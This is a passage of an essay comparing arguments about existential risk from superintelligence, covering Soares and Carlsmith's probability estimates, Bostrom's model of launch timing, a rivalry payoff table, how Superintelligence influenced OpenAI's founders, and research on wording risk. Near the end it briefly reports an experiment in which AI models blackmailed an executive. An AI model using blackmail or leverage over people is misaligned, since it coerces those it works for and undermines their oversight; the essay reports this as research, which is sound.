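Soares is right about the bias, but it explains only a small part of their disagreement. He gave his own figures for Carlsmith's three-step version, and they came to 77 per cent. For the six-step version they came to 69 per cent. Splitting the argument further therefore cost him 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were 64 points apart on the same six premises. (Carlsmith's two versions agree with each other, but he had adjusted them to be consistent, so this is no independent check.)

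Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about the fifth premise, which Soares gave a 95 per cent probability. He expected AI to pass very quickly from being too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone, so people would probably get no warning. He thought they would waste any warning they did get, and offered to bet that Covid would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed how countries treated nuclear power. He thought that if an AI killed 50 million people, governments might threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. He also said he was considering raising his own probability for this premise.

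### Build it, stop, or wait a little

People who accept something like these premises give very different advice. The table lists four examples, with the further beliefs or assumptions behind them.

| Source | Advice | Further beliefs or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Promote Friendly AI | Researchers can solve the problem, and a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce. |
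| MIRI, 2025 | Stop | Researchers won't solve it in time, and governments can enforce a halt. |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Develop AI fairly quickly, then perhaps pause briefly before full use | Success would bring very long lives. For the sake of analysis, the paper counts only the interests of people now alive. |
| Carlsmith, 2026 | Prepare to restrain AI, and keep working on safety | Future generations matter a great deal, and a ban of several decades would be hard to keep up. |

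Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may be surprised that his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people already die every day.

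His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The long lives do most of the work here. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

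Waiting may also make the launch safer, so Bostrom adds a version with a choice of launch dates. In this version, a long delay is best only if the risk starts very high and safety research progresses at a middling pace. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting gains little. He expects the most useful pause to come late, once developers have a finished system to study.

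The result depends on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive. The last sentence of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had called reducing existential risk the principal moral priority from an impersonal point of view, which includes people who don't yet exist. A 2003 paper of his had shown that, from that point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made the future safer. The online version of *Optimal Timing* opens with a note that he left out the impersonal analysis to save space. When a commenter there questioned his focus on people alive today, he replied that he wouldn't argue it was the correct one. His earlier and later advice can therefore differ even if his opinion of AI hasn't changed.

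Bostrom doesn't think that the paper supports a policy by itself, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move research into secret military programmes, create a police apparatus that becomes totalitarian, or never end. Nearly all of these are claims about what could happen. They show that a pause has dangers, as the paperclip machine does for superintelligence, but not how likely those dangers are.

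In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith answers Bostrom with a rough calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. Even if superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks waiting would easily achieve this for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

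Part of his difference with Bostrom is in the death rate. A constant rate that leaves people 40 more years on average is 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the rate at which people are dying now, because so much of the world's population is young. If a launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay has to lower that by about 1.25 points at the higher rate, but only about 0.4 at the lower one. (Both figures ignore the value of the extra year itself.)

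Carlsmith also criticises some people who agree with him about slowing down. They would restrain AI even if the risk were 1 per cent or less, or until there was something like a formal proof of safety. He thinks they forget that waiting has dangers too.

### A rival's plans

Carlsmith's own career shows that even a high estimate of the risk need not determine what someone does. When he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He thought its benefits didn't justify the risk, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company, Anthropic included, to build superintelligence with current knowledge. Still, he went there to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. One commenter said his post read like a full justification for refusing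 the job. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently.

He thought the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else would do it anyway. To show how much depends on this, he gave an example in which the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it, 60 per cent if your rival builds it first, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes. To complete the example with invented values, suppose a surviving world is worth 1 to you if you lead it, 0.5 if your rival does, and 0.75 if you share it.

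| | Your rival rushes | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush, and win | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| You hold back | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68 |

In this example, each side does best by doing whatever its rival will do, whether that is rushing or holding back. Two governments with identical views about AI could therefore make opposite choices because they view each other differently. Carlsmith finds the example hopeful, since neither side has a reason to break a slow-down that both expect to last. He admits that this fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger and will rush regardless. Karnofsky, who has also joined Anthropic, thinks that too many of those involved actually want to race.

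Some advice is more cautious and does not recommend a course of action. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, lists considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy, and addresses states, companies, investors and charities. Such advice is easier to defend than "stop" or "build it first", but two readers could follow it conscientiously and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence.

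### What influential readers did

*Superintelligence* reached wealthy readers soon after it came out in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015, and he and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

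A warning about superintelligence thus helped inspire a company that set out to build it. Altman had told Musk in an email that May that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. This is close to the institute's old argument for building Friendly AI before a careless group built something worse. Both arguments depend on doubt that AI development can be stopped.

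Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, made AI risk a major priority in 2016 and committed $30 million to OpenAI the next year. Karnofsky had already accepted that AI could be dangerous when he was advising donors against giving to the Singularity Institute, so his change of mind about where the money should go probably did not come from a better argument for the two theses.

Powerful people also read the blunter early texts. The founders of the AI company DeepMind met an important early investor, Peter Thiel, through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, before either thesis was in print. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If he is right, the early texts got founders' attention without academic caution but didn't persuade them to stop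 developing AI.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability and proposes no specific action. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Those three executives didn't sign it, and no leading company announced a pause. This suggests that people agreed more easily on the danger than on the remedy, although the two documents differ in other ways too.

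*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025, but sales don't show how many readers it persuaded. Its influence is easier to trace among people who were already worried. Carlsmith borrows its comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, to argue that humanity can make a huge effort when it has to. He rejects the idea that people working on AI safety should largely give up technical research to campaign for restraint.

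As the head of an AI company, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has his own reasons to care about wording. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he tells readers to avoid "doomerism" and calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was trying to help but was also narrowing the range of possible actions and attacking anyone who spoke too plainly.

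### Tests of wording

A few experiments have tested how people respond to such language. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. It is weak evidence about whether "will" works better than "could", and about how people would vote or donate.

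Research on other subjects suggests that the way writers express uncertainty affects how much readers trust them. In 2020, a team led by the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles found that people trusted a figure only slightly less when the writer admitted it was uncertain. Most of the drop occurred when the uncertainty was stated in words, and giving a numerical range reduced trust very little.

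Verbal hedges also mean different things to different people. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", by which he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Betz uses the same phrase to summarise what Bostrom thought about a superintelligence explosion. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent may be wrong, but it doesn't have this ambiguity.

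Some researchers have tried to persuade with demonstrations instead. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the experiment in which models blackmailed an executive was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers who had never thought about the danger (quoted in Willison 2026). The experiment involves real models, unlike the paperclip machine, and its story is easy to retell.

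### The machines kept changing

It is very hard to tell how much any of this wording mattered, because AI was improving the whole time. *Superintelligence* came out two years after neural networks began winning image-recognition contests easily, and a few months after Google bought DeepMind. The one-sentence statement came six months after ChatGPT and less than three months after GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its best-known signatories, had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, and he said that recent progress had changed his mind about how soon they might arrive.

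The 2025 book appeared at a less helpful moment. According to *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), prominent people in the industry were expressing doubts about the path ahead towards the end of that year, and even chief executives were talking about a financial bubble. A few weeks later, new models were much better at writing software, and confidence returned. Any comparison of the book's effect in December and February would also have picked up the effect of this news.

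Seeing what AI systems can do may move some people more than any argument about them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is an account of feeling the danger for the first time. It describes how much current models can do and adds that progress isn't slowing down.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Bostrom's 2012 paper and his 2014 book. They contain almost the same two theses, with the same qualifiers, but only the book drew Musk and Altman to the issue, so the wording of the theses can't explain the difference. The book also had a chapter asking whether doom was the default outcome and a publisher with a publicity department, and it came out after two more years of progress in AI. Nobody can say which of these mattered most.
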